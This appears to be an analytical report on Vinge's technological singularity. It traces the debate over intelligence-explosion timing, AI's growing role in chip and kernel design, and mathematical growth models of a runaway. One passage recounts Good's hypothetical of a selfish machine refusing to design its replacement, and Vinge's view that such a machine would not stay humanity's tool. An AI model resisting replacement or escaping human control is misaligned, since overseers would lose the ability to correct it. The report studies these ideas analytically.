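
| Growth in each engineer's output per generation | Time for the first four generations |
|--|--|
| None | 2, 4, 8 and 16 years |
| 2 times | 2 years each |
| 2.5 times | 2, 1.6, 1.3 and 1 years |

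If engineers' output doesn't grow, the hardware curve levels off, as Vinge feared. If output doubles each generation, progress is steady, as Hanson described. After ten generations, each engineer does about a thousand times as much work, yet new chips arrive no faster than before. Progress accelerates only in the last row. Design tools can therefore be essential to progress in computing, and improve enormously, without causing a runaway, which would require them to improve faster than the work gets harder.

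### How Vinge's argument differs from Good's

Vinge quotes Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine and says it captures the essence of the runaway. His own remarks on design describe what happens before that machine exists.

| | Good | Vinge |
|--|--|--|
| Where the loop starts | With an ultraintelligent machine | With computers and design programs already in use |
| What improves | The intelligence of machines, and with it their ability to design | At first hardware and design tools, later intelligence itself |
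| Whether it needs a single machine | One is enough, though several could join up | No: an industry of people and machines runs the early loop, and a network could run the later one |
| What would count as failure | A ceiling on machine intelligence, or ever smaller improvements | Hardware that levels off because people can't automate its design |

If Vinge's early loop eventually produced a machine cleverer than people, Good's loop could start from there. Each improvement in Good's loop might still be smaller or slower than the last. Success in the early loop would be weak evidence about whether this would happen, because programs that help people design chips might be very useful and still be unable to redesign themselves.

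Vinge's early loop also avoids Good's worry about a selfish machine that refuses to design its own replacement. A chip-layout program doesn't decide whether to be replaced, and the companies that use it want a better one. The worry applies again once machines start to make such decisions themselves, a stage Vinge thought Good had neglected. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

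Vinge's early loop has the advantage that anyone can check it today. But even if design tools are taking over more work and hardware is still improving, an explosion may not follow, as the steady middle case in the chip example shows.

### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

In the essay's abstract, Vinge says that people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the previous thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge gave fixed dates in the NASA text, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range was reasonable.

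Vinge based the forecast largely on the hardware trend, but it does not follow from the figures he cites. Moravec estimated that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, which means between 2002 and 2032 if counted from the 1992 workshop. Vinge also expected many false starts in the software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. For them to arrive by his deadline of 2030, hardware would probably have to match the brain well before 2032.

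As of December 2026, the event has not happened, and four years remain before it would be later than Vinge expected. AI systems now outdo people at many intellectual tasks, including much programming and some mathematical research, but no system outdoes them at everything. The abstract's thirty years ended in March 2023, but that forecast was about having the means to create superhuman intelligence, which is harder to check than whether a superhuman machine exists.

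The four routes make the forecast harder to judge. Vinge would count people linked closely enough to computers as superhumanly intelligent, and in 1993 he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. On a loose reading, part of the forecast had already come true when he made it. But he says the essence of the Singularity is an intellectual runaway, and in that sense the forecast is still unsettled.

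### The 1998 debate on timing

Vinge expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he imagined a post-human era beginning within a month or two, or even a day or two. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to write critical comments on the idea. Thirteen did so, though Good was not among them, and Vinge replied. A two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. In his introduction to the collection, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that earlier conversations had rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it properly.

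Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise if technical progress continued for another few years, and the second was that the progress it brought would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim covers how fast events would move once such an intelligence existed.

Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity*, a message to an email list, that speed was the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might well appear, and transform the world in ways that are hard to imagine, if our descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge seemed to expect this within a few decades, with the transformation itself taking only a few years. According to Hanson, Vinge had signalled that he was reasonable by admitting that a slower transition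 was possible, but had given no analysis to support the fast one.

Vinge had defended a fast transition by repeating his comparison with evolution. Natural selection came first, then people who could run simulations in their heads, and now machines that could run them faster. Each stage was, or would be, much quicker than the one before. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with processor speed. He objected that progress had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains had not, and that computers had become much faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. He added that even if processor speed did matter, Vinge would still have to say by how much.

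The first objection shows that something other than processor speed can accelerate progress, which Vinge could accept, but the second is more damaging. Hal Finney, a participant in the email discussion, answered that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to make a noticeable difference, and that this could change within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their existing rate, the economy would perhaps double every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he was not sure it was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

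The philosopher Max More also objected to the idea of a sudden runaway. He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. People already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and they have not used it to make themselves much cleverer. A very fast machine would still have to wait for the results of experiments and work with slower people and companies. More expected a "Surge" instead of a Singularity. Nobody can copy or freely rewrite a brain as engineers can a program, which weakens his comparison with people, but his point about waiting applies to any machine that needs facts it cannot calculate.

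Vinge did not really answer More on speed. He referred back to his comparison with evolution and said he hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer. But when he ranked possible futures in the email discussion, he put a very sudden runaway first, starting among many small connected computers. He ranked second a future with no Singularity, in which people never learn to manage the complexity of software. He admitted that betting on such things was foolish. In response, Hanson gave up trying to get a clear position from him, and complained that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of his concept of the Singularity and that he was unwilling to defend them.

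Vinge's later notes define a "hard takeoff" as a transition to superhuman control that takes only a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" as one that takes decades, perhaps more than a century. His evidence does little to show which is more likely. Comparing people with natural selection may suggest that a new kind of thinker could speed up progress, but it doesn't show how long the transition would take.

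### Vinge's own strongest objection

In the same notes, Vinge says that his 1993 discussion of levelling off missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which is that even if computers have enough raw power, people may be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He had already turned this argument into a mock law in his reply to More. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware.

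Under this logarithmic law, software effectiveness rises by the same amount each time hardware power doubles. If each doubling adds one point, ten doublings make the hardware about a thousand times as powerful but add only ten points. Exponential progress in hardware would therefore bring only linear progress in software. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure software effectiveness.

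In 1993 Vinge worried that people would be unable to automate the design of hardware. On the later view, they could do so and still not reach a Singularity, because the difficult design problem is in the software. Steady improvement in hardware would then be poor evidence that a Singularity was coming.

Vinge suggested watching how people build their largest systems. If they kept designing them as predictable engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought a Singularity was more likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. He called this unusually wild speculation, but it has held up fairly well. Engineers now train the neural networks behind the most capable AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour rule by rule.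 These networks resemble brains only loosely, and their builders still do a lot of ordinary software engineering.

Sandberg also commented on the essay, and in reply Vinge named a sign that relates more directly to design. If a Singularity was truly developing, the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers.

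## How far the design of chips and low-level software has been automated

Vinge predicted that hardware would level off if people could not automate its design, and so far it has not. Intel's Pentium processor of 1993 had about 3.1 million transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, so the count doubled about every two years. These figures don't show what would have happened without automation, but other records show how much of the design work machines took over and how badly the industry thought it needed them.

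A new chip starts as a specification of what it should do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn this into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock. Logic synthesis converts the code into a network of gates, small circuits that each perform one logical operation. Layout then determines where the gates and wires go on the chip. Engineers verify the design at every stage, and when they are satisfied, they send it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

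Early chip engineers drew layouts by hand. Programs for simulating circuits spread in the 1970s, and logic synthesis tools reached the market in the late 1980s. Synthesis let an engineer describe a circuit's behaviour and leave the details to a program, as compilers had done for software since the 1950s. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity*, Anirudh Devgan, who runs the design-software company Cadence, roughly estimates that transistor-level design, ready-made cells and the reuse of finished blocks each raised productivity about tenfold. He expects another hundredfold gain from AI, though his company sells AI design tools.

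### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s, these gains seemed too slow. IEEE's *Design Productivity* describes a "design productivity gap" between the number of transistors that fit on a chip and the number that designers can use correctly. In 1997 the industry consortium SEMATECH warned that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 percent a year and design capability by only about 20 percent. At those rates, the gap would widen almost fivefold in ten years. But according to Foster's *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013), the industry never felt the effects.

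Chip companies planned their research through a joint roadmap known as ITRS. Its design chapter, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), shared SEMATECH's worry and called the cost of design the greatest threat to further progress. Microprocessor teams already had twice as many engineers checking designs as producing them. The chapter concluded that without a steady supply of new design methods, costs would become prohibitive or chips would have to do less, which is close to what Vinge had said eight years earlier.

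*International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009) repeated the warning, but it also contains figures that help explain why the crisis never came.

| Year | What changed | Gates per designer per year |
|--|--|--|
| 1990 | Design in register-transfer code | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams place and wire blocks automatically | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from code to layout | 9,090 |
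| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | One set of tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 |
| 2003 | One set of tools for verification | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling at a level above register-transfer code | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processors on one chip | 1,200,000 |

Productivity rose 300-fold in 19 years, or about 35 percent a year, much faster than SEMATECH's 20 percent. The productivity levels are rough estimates that the market research firm Gartner Dataquest made for the roadmap, and a Japanese working group's figures for 1999 were six to twelve times higher.

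Much of this gain came from copying designs rather than from machines doing design. Multiplying the steps in the table gives a factor of about 18 from reusing finished blocks, another 2 from repeating identical processors, and about 8 from everything else, including all the better tools. Copying a block that somebody else designed is closer to Hanson's claim that groups can manage systems no single member understands than to automated design. Still, reuse on this scale would be unworkable without programs that fit the blocks together and check the result.

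The roadmap's example for 2009 is a chip for portable devices with 31.6 million gates. One designer would have needed 7,900 years to design it at the 1990 rate and about 26 years at the 2009 rate. ITRS estimated that designing its hardware would cost $15.7 million, compared with about $1.8 billion without the innovations of 1993 to 2007. Nobody would have paid $1.8 billion, so the realistic alternative was a much simpler chip.

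Vinge was therefore largely right that progress in hardware depended on better design methods, but none of the methods in the table needed anything like human intelligence.

They did not produce a runaway either. ITRS calculated that productivity had to more than double with each generation of chips just to keep design costs from rising exponentially. This supports Hanson's explanation of why much better tools had not accelerated Moore's law. Design costs rose anyway. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the expected cost of developing a chip almost triples between two recent manufacturing generations, 7 and 5 nanometres, and that there aren't enough engineers to meet demand. Vinge had said that such shortages would disappear if a Singularity was developing.

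### What slowed down in the 2000s

One measure of hardware, clock speed, did level off at about the time Vinge named. The number of ticks per second had risen for decades, but from about 2004 it stayed at a few billion.

For many years, engineers could lower the voltage whenever transistors shrank, so chips could run faster without getting hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down because at very low voltages too much current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. By 2009, according to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), designers had to keep a chip's total power flat while the amount of logic on it grew exponentially.

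Engineers knew how to design processors with faster clocks but couldn't keep them cool, so the limit was heat rather than the design complexity Vinge had blamed. Better design tools can save some power but can't eliminate leakage current.

The heat problem did create more design work. Companies put several processors on each chip, so they could repeat the same hardware design, but programmers had to divide the work among the processors. For the roadmap's example chip, software cost $29.6 million to design in 2009, almost twice as much as the hardware. Vinge's later worry about software was more justified than his original one. The end of easy speed gains also pushed companies towards specialised chips (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020, *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). These take years to design, so designers have to guess what AI models will need by the time the chips are ready.

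### Google's chip layouts

Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie were researchers at Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), they and their colleagues described a method for floorplanning, the part of layout that arranges a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score. The program places the blocks one at a time and scores higher for shorter wires and less crowding. The researchers wrote that floorplanning had defied automation for five decades and took engineers months, while their method took under six hours.

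That description of the starting point is generous, because ITRS dates design teams' use of automatic block placement to 1993, and programs for it were already on sale. The later dispute was over whether Google's method beat the existing software.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, concluded in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google's chip-layout method did not outperform existing ones. He drew on two evaluations in which it did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. He also complained that Google had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results.

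*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) is the reply from Google's side. Its best point is that one of the evaluations skipped pre-training, in which the program first practises on other chips. In Google's own test on an open-source processor, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. The evaluators also used half as many graphics processors and about a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience, stopped training early, and tested on older kinds of chip. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Markov co-wrote the other evaluation without saying so, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated Google's original paper and upheld it with an addendum.

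These are good reasons to distrust the size of the gap that Markov reports, but weaker evidence that the method is better than its rivals. In a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, the method beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties, but the software licences forbid publishing such comparisons, so outsiders can't check the details. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), an academic study since revised with newer Google code, asks other groups to try their methods on shared test cases. Those tests would do more to settle the question than further argument about who disclosed what.

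Google's use of the method is harder to dismiss. The method supplied 10 layouts for a TPU that taped out in 2020, 15 for another in 2021 and 25 for a third in 2022. Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, which is plausible for a project worth billions. Google trains its models on TPUs, so the layouts did contribute to later AI systems, but we can't work out how much faster the whole chip became just from knowing that some blocks were better arranged.

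Google claims that AI improved on the older placement software, but Markov argues that ordinary software was already better. This dispute hardly matters for Vinge's argument, because a machine does the work in either case. It matters more to people who expect AI to speed up chip design beyond its old trend.

### AlphaEvolve and code for AI chips

Google's next system, AlphaEvolve, works on software as well as circuits. Versions of Google's language model Gemini propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each result, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports gains in several areas.

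| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|--|--|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing power |
| Code for multiplying large matrices in Gemini | 23 percent faster |
| Total time to train Gemini, as a result | 1 percent shorter |
| FlashAttention, a much-used piece of code for running language models | Up to 32.5 percent faster |
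| An arithmetic circuit in a future TPU | Unnecessary bits removed, size of gain not given |

The second and third rows are related. The matrix code is a kernel, a small program that performs one heavily used calculation on a chip. Making it 23 percent faster shortened training by only 1 percent, which implies that it had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Gemini thus helped to speed up the training of Gemini. This is the kind of loop Vinge and Good had in mind, but a very weak one. Halving the training time would take about seventy successive cuts of that size.

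The 0.7 percent is also small, though on a fleet of a million machines it would be like adding 7,000 without buying them. The effect on engineers may matter more in the long run. Google DeepMind says that tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If so, engineers can tune many kernels that nobody had time for.

A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It proposed a circuit that engineers found counterintuitive but built into the silicon. It also found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of recently used data, in two days instead of months. Substrate, a company working on chip manufacturing, used it to make its simulations of lithography (printing circuits onto silicon) run several times faster.

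All of these tasks have an automatic test. A program can measure whether a kernel is faster, and verification tools can check that a rewritten circuit still gives the right answers. Decisions about whether a new chip should exist and what it should be good at are much harder to score.

Many other groups have worked on kernels for the same reason. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a paper on self-improvement in writing kernels, cites a 2025 Nvidia experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and half a dozen AI agent systems from 2025 and 2026.

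### The chips of 2026

The most ambitious case so far is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) says that its own models sped up parts of the work, which took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, says nine months is half the typical time.

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts the nine months from the first register-transfer code. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the team, which they still consider extremely fast. The months before the first code went at least partly into the architecture, where people still make most of the decisions.

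It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI, because nobody built the same chip without it for comparison. Broadcom has long experience turning designs into silicon, and Shan and colleagues also credit a strong team, a lot of money and pragmatic choices. The gains on individual circuits are clearer. ServeTheHome reports a 56 percent improvement over the human baseline on one multiplier circuit. The whole matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, shrank by 10 percent. AI also let the team make major changes up to the day they froze the code.

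AI now writes much of the software for the chip too. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code ran selected parts of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Within two months, AI also helped the team get good performance from three models that weren't in the original plan.

The finished chip, Jalapeño, did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia systems on three models. Shan and colleagues, who watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, think Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is a fairer comparison. Jalapeño still produced more output than Rubin for the same power, at about the same cost.

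A more efficient chip could make the next AI system cheaper to build, but OpenAI's Jalapeño will do so only indirectly. It runs finished models and isn't designed to train new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out. Jalapeño could help by running the AI agents that design later chips, or by freeing other chips for training.

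Other groups have had AI do nearly all the work after the specification. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an AI agent 219 words of requirements. In 12 hours, the agent produced a complete layout for a simple processor with about the performance of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. According to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the first version was poor at reasoning about architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. In 80 hours, its successor designed a chip for running language models.

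The start-up Architect Labs announced a similar AI chip in August 2026. Two people wrote the specification, and AI did the rest in under two weeks. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to try out a circuit. Peddie (2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

These results are impressive, but they cover only the middle of the design process. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), the agents wrote the code and ran 115 simulations, but a person set the goals, suggested the main architectural ideas, approved the work and decided when to stop. Ordinary chip companies may soon work in a similar way. Synopsys planned to release seven design agents by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

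### After the design is finished

A faster kernel can run on thousands of existing chips as soon as it passes its tests, but a better chip design must first be manufactured, and may have to be fixed and manufactured again if verification missed a mistake.

According to ITRS in both 2001 and 2009, manufacturing took weeks and design took months or years. For Jalapeño, design is no longer the longest stage. The chip taped out in November 2025, and the first samples were running AI models in early 2026. In August 2026 the factory was still making a revised version with about 25 percent more performance per watt. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually over 2027, with most of the output late that year.

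Going from the first register-transfer code to large-scale production took about 34 months, and the celebrated nine months of design work were only about a quarter of that. If AI had done that work in an afternoon, the process would still have taken 25 months. Chips would arrive about a third faster, and further improvements in design speed would make no difference. Older TPUs had a similar wait. Google taped out its Trillium chip in October 2022 and announced it in May 2024.

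AI can shorten some of this wait, for example by writing test software or finding faults in the first samples. But the chemical and mechanical steps in a factory take a minimum time however good the design is, and engineers can't measure how long chips last until they have finished ones. When existing factories are full, making more chips also requires building new factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Jalapeño, began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Better designs can relieve the shortage a little, since smaller circuits fit more computing power on each slice of silicon.

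## When feedback gives steady growth and when it gives a runaway

AI already speeds up parts of chip design and low-level programming. Whether such gains build into a runaway depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how much harder the next one is to find. Hans Moravec put Vinge's version of the loop into equations in 1999.

### Moravec's first equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, works with two quantities. W is the world's knowledge, and V is the speed and memory of a computer. He assumes that equal additions to knowledge always multiply computer power by the same factor:

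V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. Moravec chose his units to eliminate all other constants. The outcome then depends on who adds to W and how fast. Below, dW/dt is the rate at which W grows over time t.

Suppose a fixed number of people do all the research at a steady pace, without help from computers. Then dW/dt = 1, which gives W = t and V = exp(t). Computer power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law.

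Now suppose computers do all the research, and a computer that is twice as fast adds knowledge twice as fast. Then dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t. Time runs from negative values up to zero, where V becomes infinite. V is 1 at one unit of time before zero, 2 at half a unit, and 4 at a quarter of a unit. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the four-year example at the start of this report.

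Moravec thought the most realistic case was that people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. In that case, dW/dt = 1 + V, where 1 is the contribution from people and V is the contribution from machines. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0. The table shows this growth if people alone would double computer power every two years.

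| Machines' contribution to research, compared with people's | Growth of computer power, compared with Moore's law | Time left before infinity |
|--|--|--|
| 1 percent | 1 percent faster | 13.3 years |
| 10 percent | 10 percent faster | 6.9 years |
| Equal | Twice as fast | 2 years |
| Ten times as large | 11 times as fast | 3.3 months |

For most of this history, machine researchers speed up progress very little. Seven years before the model becomes infinite, progress is only a tenth faster than it would be without them. Anyone who extended the early exponential trend would expect machines to match people's contribution on exactly the date when the model becomes infinite.

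In the same note, Moravec calls V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions whose gains multiply, such as a sorting method that halves the computation and a circuit design that fits twice as many gates into the same space. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or weakens its effect, and searching through a growing store of knowledge also takes computing power.

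He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and power. The infinity remained when he replaced W in the formula with its square root, or even its fourth root. It disappeared when computer power was proportional to knowledge, V = W, which gives exponential growth. It returned with V = W², which he justified by assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. The solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Moravec had expected no infinity between V = W and V = W², and was surprised to find that the boundary between exponential and infinite growth lies there.

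### Any exponent above one

Four years later he found the boundary. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaces W and V with a single quantity x, which starts at 1 and feeds its own growth:

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n)

The solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. If n is 1, the exponent in the growth equation is 2 and x becomes infinite after one unit of time. If n is 100, the exponent is 1.01 and it takes a hundred units. Any exponent above 1 makes x infinite in a finite time, but as n grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1, that time also grows without limit, and the solution approaches exp(t).

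The growth rate of x, meaning its percentage growth per unit of time, is proportional to x^(1/n). Every doubling of x therefore multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. These times always add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many doublings. In the next table, x starts at a growth rate that, if constant, would double it every two years.

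| Exponent | x after ten years | Date of infinity |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 32 | Never |
| 1.01 | 34 | 289 years |
| 1.1 | 70 | 29 years |
| 1.5 | Already infinite | 5.8 years |
| 2 | Already infinite | 2.9 years |

Knowing that a growth equation diverges is of little use without knowing when. With an exponent of 1.01, the model has a singularity, but for the first ten years hardly anyone could tell its growth from steady growth, and something the equation leaves out would almost certainly intervene within three centuries.

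Some economists have rejected such equations because of the infinity. In a paper Sandberg discusses, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time and cannot have started from nothing at a definite date in the past. In this family of equations, only an exponent of exactly 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg disagrees with their argument because an infinity only marks a model's limits. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the true exponent were the one value that gives steady growth.

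### Kurzweil's double exponential

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised accelerating change, discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge. He doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1, and preferred

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

where log is the natural logarithm, the reverse of exp. Moravec's solution is x = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, but x stays finite on every date. If the factor in brackets is squared, the infinity returns, at t = 1.

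Kurzweil's argument for the logarithm, as Sandberg reports it, is based on networks. If the number of internet users doubles, the internet serves twice as many people, which accounts for the factor x. But its value to each user rises by much less, perhaps only with the logarithm of the network's size. This is plausible for networks but less convincing for research, where one discovery can make many others easier.

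The difference between Kurzweil's equation and Moravec's is like that between simple and compound interest. Suppose the first doubling of x raises its growth rate by 7 percent. If each later doubling adds that same amount to the growth rate, x grows as a double exponential, but if each later doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.07, x reaches a singularity.

| Doublings so far | Growth rate if each adds 0.07 | Growth rate if each multiplies by 1.07 |
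|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 29.5 |

After five doublings, x has grown 32-fold and the two growth rates differ by about 4 percent. No historical series on computing or knowledge is accurate enough to tell them apart. Moravec had already noted that his runaway curve might look exponential until shortly before the end. Kurzweil thought the historical record might support a double exponential, but like Hakenes and Irmen, he ruled out anything faster mainly because infinite knowledge seemed implausible.

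Sandberg also criticises an earlier model of Kurzweil's, in which knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to the resources people spend on computing. Those resources grow exponentially for reasons outside the model, which produces the double exponential. Sandberg asks why better technology would not increase those resources too. Even a little of this feedback gives the model a singularity again.

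### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, published a model that included money long before this exchange. The model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), begins when machines reach roughly human ability in fields such as computer science. C is the effective number of computer scientists, counting both people and machines, and equals 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. A dash marks a rate of change over time.

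C′ = Rx

(log x)′ = aC

Spending enlarges the research community, and a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. The constant a, which Solomonoff writes as A, determines how fast this happens. He assumed that the human community alone doubles x every four years, so a is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per year.

To solve the model, divide the first equation by the second and integrate, which gives Rx = a(C² − 1)/2 + R. Since C′ = Rx,

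C′ = a(C² − 1)/2 + R

For large C, the right-hand side grows with C², so C reaches infinity for any positive R. Integrating from C = 1, this happens after about 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, which are slightly too late, and Sandberg's survey repeats them.

Spending a hundred times less delays the point where growth becomes infinite by only 17 years. Computing gets cheaper even if the machines contribute nothing, so a poor sponsor can wait about 13 years and buy ten times as much computing for the same money.

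In Solomonoff's example, ten thousand machines, each with the power of a brain, cost $100 million in total. Spending $10 million a year corresponds to R = 0.1 and gives his figure of about 11 years until the infinity. With $10 billion a year, R would be 100 and the infinity would come after about six months. Because the model contains no delays, it produces this absurd result, even though no amount of money would get several generations of chips through a factory in six months.

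Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he expected the research community to grow to at least 100 times its size within those 11 years. He said the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. Past declines had relied on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that for those not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

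### The returns to research

Solomonoff's second equation assumes that a community twice as large always makes progress twice as fast. It leaves out Hanson's point that the work also gets harder. Economists include that difficulty in an equation for the growth of ideas, which goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995:

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of a technology. For AI software, A could be efficiency, which doubles when a program does the same job with half the computation. S is research effort, measured, for example, by the number of researchers. The constants λ (lambda) and β (beta) measure how strongly each factor matters.

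λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. β describes how much harder ideas become to find. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the progress that the same effort brings by 29 percent. If S stays fixed and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the next takes 17 and the one after that 24. Without extra effort, progress fades.

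Full automation changes S. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. S is then proportional to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Moravec's equation of 2003, with 1/n equal to λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, a doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings of software, which supply 1.2 doublings of effort for the next round. If r is 0.8, each round supplies less than the round before it.

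The condition is easy to state and easy to over-read. In every row below, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling's length, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Date of infinity |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 13.9 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

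The date in the last column is the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−(λ − β)). With λ = 0.6, the loop is explosive, but ten doublings take only a quarter less time than they would at a steady pace. A has to grow ten-billion-fold before progress is ten times as fast as at the start, which takes more than 13 years. With λ = 1, A only has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about three years.

Two loops can also have the same r and run at very different speeds, because r depends on the ratio of λ to β, while the speed depends on their difference. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, r is again 1.2, but the model reaches infinity after 7.7 years rather than 14.9. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to predict how fast an explosion would be.

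Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates that a later section examines. The doubling time starts at 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. They point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits.

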